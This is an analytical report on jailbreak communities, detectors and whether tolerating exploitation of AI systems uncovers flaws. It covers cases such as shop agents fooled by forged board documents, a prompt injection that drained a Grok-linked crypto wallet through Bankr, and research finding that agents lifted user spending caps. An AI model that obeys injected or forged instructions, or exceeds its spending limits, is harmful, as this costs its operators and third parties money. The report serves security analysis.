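Secrecy also matters less if other people will soon find the same jailbreak. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compares jailbreaks with ordinary chats, using a sample from more than two million conversations. It finds hardly any difference in features such as vocabulary, readability and predictability, even for jailbreaks by hackers at DEF CON. It concludes that there is a limit to how complex ordinary users' attacks become, though skilled researchers might exceed it.

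This is weak evidence that many jailbreaks are easy to rediscover. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's message and the reply as toxic, so someone who swore at a chatbot and got a rude answer could count. Simple wording can also be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

### Using posts and votes as a signal

Developers can learn from these communities which jailbreaks exist and which ones people are using. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users upload jailbreaks and vote on whether they worked. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and used them to estimate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day.

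They imagined two kinds of user. Newcomers pick well-known jailbreaks, and experienced users pick whatever is gaining votes fastest:

chance that a newcomer picks a jailbreak = its votes / all votes

chance that an experienced user picks it = its new votes / all new votes

Suppose an older jailbreak has 450 votes and gains two a day, while a newer one has 50 votes and gains 18 a day. Newcomers would pick the older one 90% of the time, but experienced users would pick it only 10% of the time. A developer that looked only at the site's most popular jailbreaks would probably notice the newer one late.

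Developers have to sift through the forums because much of what people post there is of no use to them. When the researchers sorted 2,674 distinct prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, only about a third were jailbreaks that would work with any forbidden request. They threw out 1,036 prompts from a single website, mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content.

Piet and colleagues used about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless messages to test how well a detector catches new jailbreaks. They trained it on the first month of data and left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

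Retraining the detector every week, using its own predictions as labels, solved most of this problem. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. It did just as well as a detector retrained with the correct labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most new ones by their similarity to earlier ones.

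The retrained detector did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on two kinds of software-generated jailbreak that did not appear in their data. Among the attempts that got harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second system, which checked whether a suspicious prompt would also unlock other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%. But it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, or 10,000 in every million.

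This suggests that a new version of a well-known trick may not stay useful for long, even if nobody posts it. A completely new method is worth much more to its finder, and the developer's detector is less likely to catch it. Public posts about new methods would help developers most, but people have the most reason to hide those methods.

The results come from human-written, single-message jailbreaks from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The votes were only a substitute for real traffic, which developers can see directly.

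### Hiring, funding and bans

Developers have paid attention to these communities from the start. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked on professional red teams and relied on Twitter to build their own collections of techniques. One described starting over and copying what ordinary users there were doing. Professionals from different companies also had an invitation-only Slack channel, so they did not share everything publicly either.

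Companies have also hired from the communities and paid for research on them. Alex Albert, who created JailbreakChat, went on to work for Anthropic. OpenAI and Google helped fund research by Piet and colleagues, and several developers pay for the prizes in Gray Swan's contests.

Jailbreakers and AI companies are not always on friendly terms. The best-known jailbreaker, who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, started a Discord community for pooling methods in May 2023, according to VentureBeat. In an interview with Latent Space, he discussed a dispute over whether the data from Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge should be open to everyone. People who value open sharing may be reluctant to give their best work to a company that keeps it private, even for a prize.

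Online platforms have recently become less tolerant of jailbreaking. On December 18, 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site's normal use. X, whose owner also develops the chatbot Grok, announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from January 15, 2026. Users who broke them could lose their accounts.

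PiunikaWeb thought this looked like a coordinated effort by the major platforms, but Reddit had a more specific reason to act. The Star (2025), summarizing a WIRED investigation, reports that a user of the banned forum posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user replied with an AI-generated fake. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED reported them, and a spokesperson cited its ban on intimate images made without consent.

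Some of the forum's users moved to Discord, and others took their prompts to decentralized platforms. Public discussion continued on Reddit, where the Claude forum was still open in November 2026. No one seems to have counted how many people stopped jailbreaking after the ban or how many carried on elsewhere.

The ban probably made jailbreaks a little harder for developers to track, given how slowly some spread from Discord in 2023. A developer can make up for that by joining more Discord servers, but the woman in the photo could do very little to protect herself while the forum was open.

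## What happened when people could take money from AI systems

Most jailbreakers gain attention, amusement or a forbidden answer. But some AI systems control money or goods, and people have persuaded them to give away both, sometimes with the operator's encouragement. These cases are the closest thing to a direct test of tolerated exploitation, because the losses can be measured in money and observers can often see what the operator did next.

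### Freysa, a game with a cash prize

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency. In November 2024, its developers instructed it never to release the money, then charged the public to try to persuade it. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players sent 482 messages before one player succeeded and won $47,316.

The first message cost $10. Each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, up to a limit of $4,500, and 70% of every fee went into the prize. The fee therefore doubled about every 89 messages, and the prize grew with it. Once the fee was well above $10, the fees paid so far came to roughly the current fee divided by 0.0078, so

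fee / prize ≈ 0.0078 / 0.70 ≈ 1.1%

A player who only wanted to make money should have paid for a message only if it had better than about a 1.1% chance of winning, however big the prize was. This threshold discouraged casual guesses. Somebody with a good idea could wait while other players added to the pot, but one of them might win it first. The same rivalry makes competing insiders hurry in the stock market models.

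The actual prize was about $10,000 larger than this formula implies. The developers may have put in some money at the start, or the cryptocurrency may have gained value.

Losing players paid for most or all of the prize, and the developers could earn money from every attempt. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports, based on answers the developers relayed, that half of the remaining 30% went back to players and half toward later games.

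The transfer ended the game, so the developers could not miss the loss. Outsiders could study it too, because anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code (Willison, 2024, *0xfreysa/agent*). Within about a week, the players showed that an absolute rule in an agent's instructions is not enough to protect its money.

This did not lead to a much stronger agent. In the second round, somebody won $12,920 in a similar way. The developers had capped the fee at $20, so if fees supplied the whole prize, that round lasted at least 923 messages, nearly twice as many as the first. But people probably put less thought into cheap messages, and the estimate would be lower if the developers put in any starting money. The third round, worth $20,843, was a different test because players had to make the agent declare its love.

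By February 2025, the series had moved on to a contest of influence between AI stand-ins for the players, with more than $200,000 at stake, according to Bankless' *Freysa Act IV*. The developers had little reason to make the agent unbeatable, since few people would pay to play a game nobody could win.

### Anthropic's shop and its successors

The operators did bear the losses in the office shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses. Anthropic reported that the shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, but it offered them again within days. It did not reliably learn from its mistakes, so people had to change the system around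 it.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), people at each site tried to fool the agents, usually several times a day. The company welcomed this as crowdsourced safety testing. Its staff read almost every conversation with customers and used other AI models to check the rest of what the agents did.

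Some large losses existed only on paper. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When somebody questioned the finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then canceled the orders. In another case, people posing as an Andon Labs employee persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one because a person had to approve every purchase, so Andon Labs learned about the weakness at almost no cost.

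Anthropic and Andon Labs redesigned the office shop during 2025. They moved it to newer models, let the agent see what it had paid for its stock, and gave it a way to collect payment before ordering. They also required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Finally, they added a second agent to act as chief executive, after which discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to Anthropic. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

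The chief executive probably helped little. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic thinks the fixed procedures helped much more. But the changes overlapped, and employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts. Some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. It is therefore impossible to tell from the figures how much each change contributed.

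New customers soon tested the redesign when Anthropic lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal* for three weeks in November 2025. Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted it, describes the results in an article republished by To Vima. The original version of the agent dealt with nearly 70 journalists and gave away almost all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes". It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although Stern's team returned the PlayStation.

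At first, the redesigned version did better and refused to cut prices. Then a reporter produced forged board documents, and both agents accepted them and made everything free again. Defenses that had seemed to work against Anthropic's bored employees failed against people with new ideas. Anthropic suggested that the agent had lost track of its goals as its conversation history filled up, and noted that the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers to customers.

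For Anthropic, this was cheap testing. The newsroom's losses came to roughly what GitHub pays a trusted hunter for one low-severity bug.

A later agent resisted a similar trick. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tried to break an Andon Labs purchasing agent. The agent refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter claiming that senior staff had approved a request, but it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, now doubts that humans could run the original vending machine much better. However, he has a business to promote, and one rejected letter is very little evidence that the agent can resist forgeries. General improvements in AI models may also explain more of the progress than anything the newsroom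 revealed.

Andon Labs put more money at risk in April 2026, when it opened a shop in San Francisco and gave the agent in charge $100,000, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the company wants to find out how such agents fail before other businesses rely on them. One customer got a free sweatshirt by offering to make a video about the shop, but a reporter who tried the same approach to get a candle got nothing. The shop had lost $13,000 by late April, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Wages and needlessly large orders probably caused more of that loss than haggling did.

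These trials show that an operator can learn from exploitation it tolerates, but they provide little evidence about whether profit makes people search harder for flaws. The customers were mostly having fun, and the free snacks offered them little financial reward.

### When a chatbot makes a promise

Most businesses have not invited anyone to exploit their chatbots, and they can refuse to pay. In 2023, a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1, and the dealer did not honor the deal. Refusing protects businesses from ruinous mistakes, but it leaves people with embarrassing the business as their main reason to look for flaws. If the dealer had been forced to hand over the car, many more people would have tested dealers' chatbots. Dealers would probably have removed them, at least until someone could limit what the chatbots promised.

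In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal made Air Canada pay because its customer had done nothing wrong. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Moffatt asked for C$880, according to Law360, and received about C$650 plus interest and fees. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal reasoned that customers cannot be expected to check one part of a company's website against another.

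This gives companies a reason to find false answers before customers rely on them, but the reason may be weak. The tribunal is not a court, and the case took about 15 months from the booking to the decision. Many customers would give up sooner. The expected cost to a company is

customers misled × share who successfully claim × average award

Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, each loses C$650, and 2% of them win a claim (the figures are invented). The customers lose C$650,000 in total, but the company pays only C$13,000. It might reasonably decide that checking the chatbot's answers thoroughly would cost more.

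Publicity can make up part of the difference. The Toronto BMW dealership that honored its chatbot's price did so after CBC News contacted it, according to The Drive. The dealership also found that, after a miscommunication by an employee, the chatbot had mistaken the C$27,162.79 the customer owed for the amount the dealership was willing to pay.

The British customer with the 80% discount has a much weaker claim than Moffatt, because he spent an hour creating the mistake. Hinojosa asks who should bear the cost when a customer believes a chatbot's offer. Making companies pay customers who were honestly misled, but not those who tricked the chatbot, would give companies a reason to correct misleading answers. Exploiters would have no reason to look for flaws, so a business that wanted their help would have to promise in advance to let them keep some of what they gained.

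### Agents that lost money in 2026

In May 2026, somebody used a prompt injection to take about 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000. Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions on written instructions, had created the wallet automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with it. The attacker got Grok to issue an instruction, and Bankr's agent followed it.

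Bankr's bot publicly reported the transfer, so the loss was visible almost at once, but this did not help much because nobody could reverse it. The attacker quickly sold the tokens and deleted his X profile within minutes, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

Bankr later said that 80% of the money had come back. CryptoSlate cites reports that the attacker kept some of the rest as an informal bug bounty. At the reported prices, the full 20% would be worth $31,000 to $40,000, at least four times the top payment in OpenAI's safety bounty. But a group called the DRB Task Force called the episode theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the token's community had obtained his personal details. Nobody had agreed beforehand to tolerate the exploitation, and the two sides were still discussing the remaining 20% after the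 transfer.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored messages from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the agent. After the theft, they restored the protection in a stronger form and let account owners turn off transactions triggered by replies on X. The attack exposed a gap that Bankr had already closed once, and a routine test after the rewrite could have found it without the loss of $155,000.

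Agents can also lose money without being exploited. In February 2026, a user on X asked a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde for some cryptocurrency. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the bot sent about 52 million of its own tokens, worth roughly $250,000, instead of the intended 52,000 or so. The recipient could sell them for only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. The public loss taught outsiders something about the danger, but there was no sign that it changed the bot. The developer disclosed no review of the bot's safeguards, and the bot kept offering rewards to other users.

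### Crypto's older arguments about exploitation

Long before AI agents had wallets, crypto exchanges ran on software that moved money automatically. People who exploited flaws in that software sometimes argued that they had only done what the code allowed.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated crypto exchange. Prosecutors accused him of manipulating prices there to get the money, but his lawyers argued in court that it was a "successful, legal trading strategy", according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*.

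A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in April 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict in May 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). The judge threw out his convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation and acquitted him of wire fraud. Prosecutors could still retry him on the first two charges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). An important reason for the ruling was that Mango Markets had no explicit terms banning price manipulation or requiring repayment, as The Defiant's *US Judge Overturns Avraham Eisenberg’s Convictions* reports.

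Prosecutors had tried to send Eisenberg to prison, so this was hardly tolerance. The ruling came two and a half years after the exploit, and an outsider who found a similar flaw in the meantime could not have known what would happen to him. If the chance to keep a gain is supposed to encourage people to look for flaws, they need to know the rules before they start. An AI operator can at least write down what users may not do and what they must give back.

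Crypto security specialists have written rules for people who rescue money during a theft. In August 2022, more than 300 addresses drained over $186 million from Nomad, a service for moving money between blockchains. Some belonged to people who took money to protect it from the thieves, and Nomad recovered $38.8 million from them, about a fifth of the total, according to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* (2024). But they had used the same flaw as the thieves, and a prosecutor might not have believed that they were protecting the money.

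The Security Alliance, a nonprofit, responded with an agreement that crypto projects can adopt in advance. Its main terms, given in Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor*, require rescuers to return the money within 72 hours and give them 10% of what they recover, up to $1 million. The page lists 29 projects that have adopted the agreement, with combined assets of more than $20 billion. In *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement*, samczsun, dickson and Alexu proposed it for the naming service ENS, arguing that ordinary procedures are too slow to save money during an attack.

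The agreement protects a rescuer only if someone else has already started the attack. Otherwise a thief could empty a project, return 90% and call himself a rescuer. The Security Alliance says that anyone who breaks even one requirement counts as an attacker. The person who took Grok's tokens started the attack, so he would have counted as an attacker however much he gave back.

The cap also limits what a rescuer can earn. A single rescuer who had recovered all $38.8 million of the rescued Nomad money would receive $1 million, or about 2.6%. That may be enough for people who want to help, but it will not persuade many thieves to become rescuers.

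This narrow kind of tolerated exploitation does little to uncover flaws, because someone else is already using the flaw when the rescue begins, but less money is lost while the operator works on a repair. An AI operator could adopt similar terms for agents with wallets and name an address where bystanders may send money that an attacker is about to take.

### Which losses were useful

The cases involving AI systems differ most in who paid and in what the operator did afterward.

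| Case | Who could gain | Who bore the loss | When the operator could notice | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Paying players | Mostly the losing players | At once | New rules and games, but a similar trick won the second round |
| Anthropic and Andon Labs' shops | Customers | The operators | Usually quickly, from the conversations | New tools, procedures and models |
| Air Canada | Nobody was exploiting it | First the customer, then the airline | When the customer asked for a refund | The airline had to pay damages |
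| Bankr | The attacker | A wallet that Bankr said it did not control | At once | Bankr restored a lost safeguard and added controls |
| Lobstar Wilde | A user who asked for money | The bot's own holdings | At once | No safeguards review disclosed |

Anthropic and Andon Labs learned the most. They paid for the mistakes themselves, could read the conversations that led to them, and had set up the shops to improve the agents. Freysa's developers also had complete records but learned less. They earned money from the attempts and had less reason to prevent the next win.

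The losses in the shops stayed small mainly because the agents could not spend money without human approval. Ordinary software or a person should enforce such limits, because a limit fails if the agent can be talked into changing it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models and found that nine bypassed policies set by users and lifted spending caps.

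Nearly all the evidence of learning comes from two companies that worked together, so it cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. But a business that rents a chatbot can often use the same methods. Between the two phases, Anthropic switched to newer general models and changed the agent's instructions, tools and procedures, but it did not train a special model for shopkeeping.

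## Whether tolerance brings more harm than it uncovers

Anthropic and Andon Labs lost little to the people who exploited their shops and learned a good deal from them. A developer that tolerates exploitation more widely also has to consider people who would otherwise have reported a flaw, because tolerance makes exploiting it more attractive.

### The finder's choice

Suppose somebody has found a flaw and cares only about money. He will report it privately if

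bounty > gain from exploiting it − (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Suppose someone who finds a flaw could gain $10,000 by exploiting it, with a 20% chance of a $30,000 penalty. The penalty costs him $6,000 on average, which leaves an expected gain of $4,000, so any bounty above that will persuade him to report the flaw. If the developer promises not to punish anyone, the bounty has to exceed $10,000, so tolerance makes private reports more expensive.

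The bounty has to be larger still if he doubts that the developer will accept his report. If he expects to receive it only half the time, it has to exceed $8,000 with the penalty and $20,000 without it. He might also try to collect twice, by exploiting the flaw and then reporting it. A developer that tolerates exploitation would have to refuse bounties to people who have already taken something, or people motivated by money would have little reason to report first.

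Many people who find flaws would never exploit them, and tolerance would not change what it takes to get a report from them. The calculation matters for people who might either exploit a flaw or report it.

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, study a related problem. In their model, a software vendor sets a bounty, and then ethical and malicious hackers decide how hard to search for a severe flaw. Only the first to find it gains anything. The most profitable bounty for the vendor is

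bounty = ½ × (L + (c₁ / c₂) × W − r) − X

L is the vendor's loss if a malicious hacker wins, W is what that hacker expects to make, and r is what a find is worth to an ethical hacker's reputation. Searching costs ethical hackers c₁ and malicious hackers c₂. X is a correction that depends on c₁, the number of hackers on each side and the chance that the software contains a severe flaw.

Enforcement lowers W, and tolerance raises it. If searching costs both sides the same, each extra $1,000 that malicious hackers expect to make raises the best bounty by only $500. In the example above, removing the penalty makes exploitation worth $6,000 more, so the vendor would add $3,000 to its bounty and accept that malicious hackers will find the flaw first more often.

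Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a bounty program can exist only if the malicious hackers' advantage, W/c₂ − r/c₁, lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, either the vendor has no reason to pay or the malicious hackers have no chance of winning. Above the upper limit, competing with them costs more than it is worth. Tolerance pushes the advantage toward the upper limit, which is lower for a vendor that loses little when somebody exploits the flaw, such as a developer whose model's jailbreaks harm only third parties.

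The model treats each hacker as permanently ethical or malicious, so it leaves out the finder's choice between reporting a flaw and exploiting it. In the model, tolerance makes malicious hackers search harder but cannot turn ethical ones malicious, so the model may understate the damage. It also assumes that a successful exploit usually alerts the vendor, as supporters of tolerance hope. Even with that assumption, the vendor does worse as malicious hackers expect to make more.

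### Adding up the losses

Tolerance could still be worthwhile if it revealed flaws much sooner. Suppose a few people quietly exploit a shop's chatbot, costing the owner $100 a day, and he takes 60 days to notice. If he lets everyone keep their gains, more people join in and take less care to hide, so he loses $500 a day but notices after two days. The table compares the total losses with those from two other arrangements.

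| Arrangement | Days to notice | Total loss if repair takes 10 days | Total loss if repair takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiters stay hidden, $100 a day | 60 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| Tolerance throughout, $500 a day | 2 | $6,000 | $11,000 |
| Tolerance until the owner notices, then $100 a day | 2 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Private report, $100 a day | 2 | $1,200, plus any bounty | $2,200, plus any bounty |

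With these figures, tolerating exploitation throughout does less harm than hidden exploitation only if the repair takes under 12.5 days. Even Anthropic's emergency repair to Fable 5 took longer.

Ending tolerance as soon as the owner notices the exploitation greatly reduces his losses, but only if he can curb it, for example by limiting discounts while he works on the chatbot. A private report on the second day is better still. With a 10-day repair, the owner could pay a bounty of up to $4,800 and lose no more than if he had tolerated the exploitation throughout.

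Two days to notice may also be optimistic. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) examined past attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. A thief who finds a flaw in one can sometimes take everything it holds. Yet in half of the measurable cases, the flaw had been open to attack for more than 24 days before anyone used it. The chance of a large gain did not guarantee quick discovery, at least before AI agents joined the search.

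### Uber pays its hackers

Uber shows what can happen when a company rewards people who have already exploited a flaw. In 2014, a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in publicly visible code and downloaded data about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating. In October 2016, other hackers found the same type of key in Uber's private GitHub account, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). They took about 57 million user records, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers.

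The hackers emailed Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, ten days after he had testified to the FTC about Uber's security, and demanded money to delete the data. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program. One former prosecutor told the Daily Journal that this was ten times the normal amount. In return, the hackers signed an agreement to keep quiet, which falsely stated that they had not taken any data, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. The FTC and the public learned of the theft only in November 2017, after new managers at Uber had uncovered it.

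Uber learned very little from the payment. The theft did reveal that the company still left keys in its code, but it had known since 2014 how dangerous that was. Because Uber kept the theft secret, the people whose records were stolen could not protect themselves for a year.

The hackers also tried to extort money from LinkedIn, using data from more than 90,000 accounts at its training site, Lynda.com. They told LinkedIn that they expected a large payment because "we already helped a big corp which paid close to 7 digits", according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*. They probably meant Uber, though they were exaggerating the amount. LinkedIn refused to pay and tried to identify them.

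It is unclear from the dates whether Uber's payment caused the hackers' second attempt, against LinkedIn. Uber agreed to pay on November 16 and sent the money in two halves, on December 8 and 14. The hackers first wrote to LinkedIn on December 11, but their scheme had begun in October, so they might have approached LinkedIn anyway. The payment still gave them a success to boast about, and Uber's silence left other companies without a warning.

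A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that it rejected his petition on June 29.

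Sullivan had argued that the agreement authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit replied that only permission at the time of access counts. The judges warned that otherwise hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty terms to protect them. A company could also retroactively withdraw permission from an honest researcher. The court did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance.

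The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* objects that the ruling stops companies from deciding who may access their own systems and discourages good-faith researchers. The objection has some merit for a researcher who accidentally goes a little too far and reports it at once, since the company can no longer make her access lawful by forgiving her. But the ruling also gives companies a good reason to publish their rules early, which finders need anyway. The ruling may matter less for chatbots, because a customer who talks one into a discount is usually allowed to use the chatbot.

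A finder can also pressure a company without stealing anything. Open Bug Bounty, a nonprofit platform founded in 2014, lets people report flaws in any website, even if the owner never asked for reports. The owner and the finder settle any reward between themselves, and the finder may publish the details after 90 days. In 2017, the German news site heise pointed out that a finder could blackmail an owner by threatening to publish unless the owner paid. The platform forbids such threats. It reported 272,020 fixed flaws by the end of 2019, but that figure doesn't show how many owners felt pressured to pay. A bounty with published prices leaves less room for threats because there is less to negotiate.

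### Letting thieves keep a share

Crypto companies have often offered thieves a share of what they stole. In August 2021, a hacker robbed Poly Network in what was believed to be the largest crypto theft up to that time. According to Fortune (2021), the company thanked "Mr. White Hat" when the money started coming back, and the hacker said the company had offered a $500,000 reward, which he or she would not claim. OCCRP's *U.S. Crypto Firm Offers Hackers Bounty After Crypto Heist* (2022) reports that a year later, Nomad promised not to pursue anyone who returned at least 90% of what they had taken. DL News describes a victim who let a thief keep 10%, or $7.2 million. The thief had returned almost half of the stolen money by the time of the report.

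These offers depend on the thief's fear of punishment. A thief who has taken $1 million and may keep 10% gives up $900,000 by accepting. If he cares only about money, he should accept only if he expects punishment, or trouble spending the money, to cost him more than $900,000. A Fortune story (2021) quotes the view that the Poly Network hacker decided returning the money was the "safest option". Blockworks' *Bribing Hackers Seems to Work* counted three returned hauls in three months and quotes a security executive who suggested that the thieves might have wanted to avoid being identified. If the law let thieves keep everything, the offers would stop working on thieves who care only about money.

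Successful deals also attract more attention than refusals. *Talking Transactions* (2025) gives a broader picture from the public messages people attach to transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. It identified 5,983 messages related to attacks, including requests for the return of stolen funds, legal threats and bounty offers. Requests that offered a reward got replies 15.9% of the time, and those that tried to negotiate got replies 19.6% of the time. Both did notably better than other approaches, but most still got no reply, and a reply does not always mean that the money came back.

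No study seems to have measured whether these deals invite more theft. As a rough illustration, suppose one thief in five accepts an offer to return 90%, and the others return nothing. The average loss per theft falls by 18%. If the offers then caused 22% more thefts of the same size, total losses would be the same as without the offers. Each victim would still do better by making an offer, because other people would suffer most of the additional thefts.

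Some of those involved worry that tolerating exploitation does harm. Crema Finance, which lost $8.8 million, would not describe its negotiations in detail for fear of helping hackers, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Firms Tell Hackers to Keep Some of What They Steal*. OODA Loop reports that security specialists resent the use of "bounty" for payments of up to $10 million, because it equates thieves with researchers who report flaws for a fee.

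The deals give little support to the claim that letting people profit from flaws leads to earlier discovery. The victim already knows about the theft, and the share that the thief keeps mainly pays for the return of the money, which may be good business for the victim.

### When AI does the searching

AI lets both attackers and bounty hunters search many targets cheaply. Gervais and Zhou built an AI agent that finds flaws in smart contracts and writes working exploits. They tried it on 36 contracts that thieves had attacked, using simulated copies of the blockchains. It succeeded on 26, and the exploits were worth up to $9.33 million in total. The 432 trials cost about $335 altogether.

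They then calculated when such searching would pay. They assumed that a scan costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw the agent can exploit, and that an attacker and a bounty hunter are equally likely to find it first. The attacker takes the full value of the exploit, while the hunter receives a bounty of 10%. Their expected profits per scan are

attacker: ½ × 0.001 × value − $3

bounty hunter: ½ × 0.001 × 10% × value − $3

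An attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth $6,000, and a bounty hunter when it is worth $60,000. Between those amounts, only attackers have a financial reason to search. Attackers can also expand their searches faster, since one $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

Cheaper AI would not remove attackers' tenfold advantage, which comes entirely from the 10% bounty. At 30 cents a scan, the break-even value would fall to $600 for attackers and $6,000 for defenders. Gervais and Zhou conclude that closing the gap would require bounties close to the full value of an exploit, or defenders' costs to fall to about a tenth of attackers'.

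The calculation leaves out punishment, so it applies where exploitation is already tolerated. If each successful theft carried an expected penalty of $54,000, the attacker would also need an exploit worth $60,000 to break even. Enforcement can therefore narrow the gap too, at least for attackers the police can reach.

The calculation also leaves out owners who scan their own contracts. An owner who would lose the full value has as much reason to search for flaws as an attacker does, and on the same assumptions would also break even at $6,000. This makes the result less alarming for AI agents that hold their owners' money, but not for jailbreaks, where the developer may lose nothing if an attacker finds one first.

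### Whether punishment deters anyone now

Supporters of tolerance can reply that few offenders expect to be caught. If the finder in the first example has only a 2% chance of a $30,000 penalty, the penalty costs him $600 on average. He will then report for any bounty above $9,400, which is only $600 less than he would require if there were no penalty.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Cyber security insights into self-proclaimed virtual world hackers* (2019) asked people who said they stole property in virtual worlds whether the owners ever got the stolen items back. The most common answer was no, given by 50 respondents. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people who had been caught and had stopped stealing may have been less likely to take part.

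The criminal case against Connor Moucka, a Canadian hacker, is more informative. He pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that compromised more than 165 organizations and extorted millions of dollars. The Justice Department presents his arrest, six months after the breaches began, as proof of its commitment to catching such people. But six months was a long time for the victims, and the threat of prison had not deterred him. The arrest did at least stop him from continuing, which punishment can do even when it fails as a deterrent.

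The reply also weakens the case for tolerance. If offenders already expect to keep their gains, promising that they can gives them little new reason to search for flaws. Tolerance can attract many more searchers only if fear of punishment now deters people, and in that case removing the fear will also lead some people who would have reported flaws to exploit them instead.

An amnesty could still encourage people like Chloe, who kept a $50 discount, to explain what they did. But a shop can offer an amnesty without giving everyone permission to exploit its chatbot.

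The risk of punishment also varies widely from person to person. A thief who moves cryptocurrency through anonymous accounts may have little to fear, while a shop's customer has usually given a name and a delivery address. Professional bug hunters risk their reputations and future bounties. They are also the people most likely to report a flaw today, so a developer would lose the most by making exploitation more attractive to them.

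### Losses that somebody can cap

A business that accepts the risk and limits its own losses can avoid much of this trouble. Suppose the shop in the table lets its chatbot give away no more than $700 a week. The shop would lose at most $100 a day on average, the same as with hidden exploiters, but the owner may notice the flaw much sooner. A lower limit gives people less reason to look for flaws, though, so the owner would have to experiment to find out how much exploitation he needs to allow.

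No such limit protects people outside the business. In January 2025, Microsoft made public a lawsuit against a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI service, bypassing the safeguards and reselling access. Microsoft later said that members of the group had produced fake intimate images of celebrities. A reseller earns money for as long as the flaw stays open, and his buyers can use it without having to discover it themselves. He has to advertise, which gives the developer some chance of noticing, but letting him keep his earnings would reward him for hiding the flaw from the developer while spreading it to other people.

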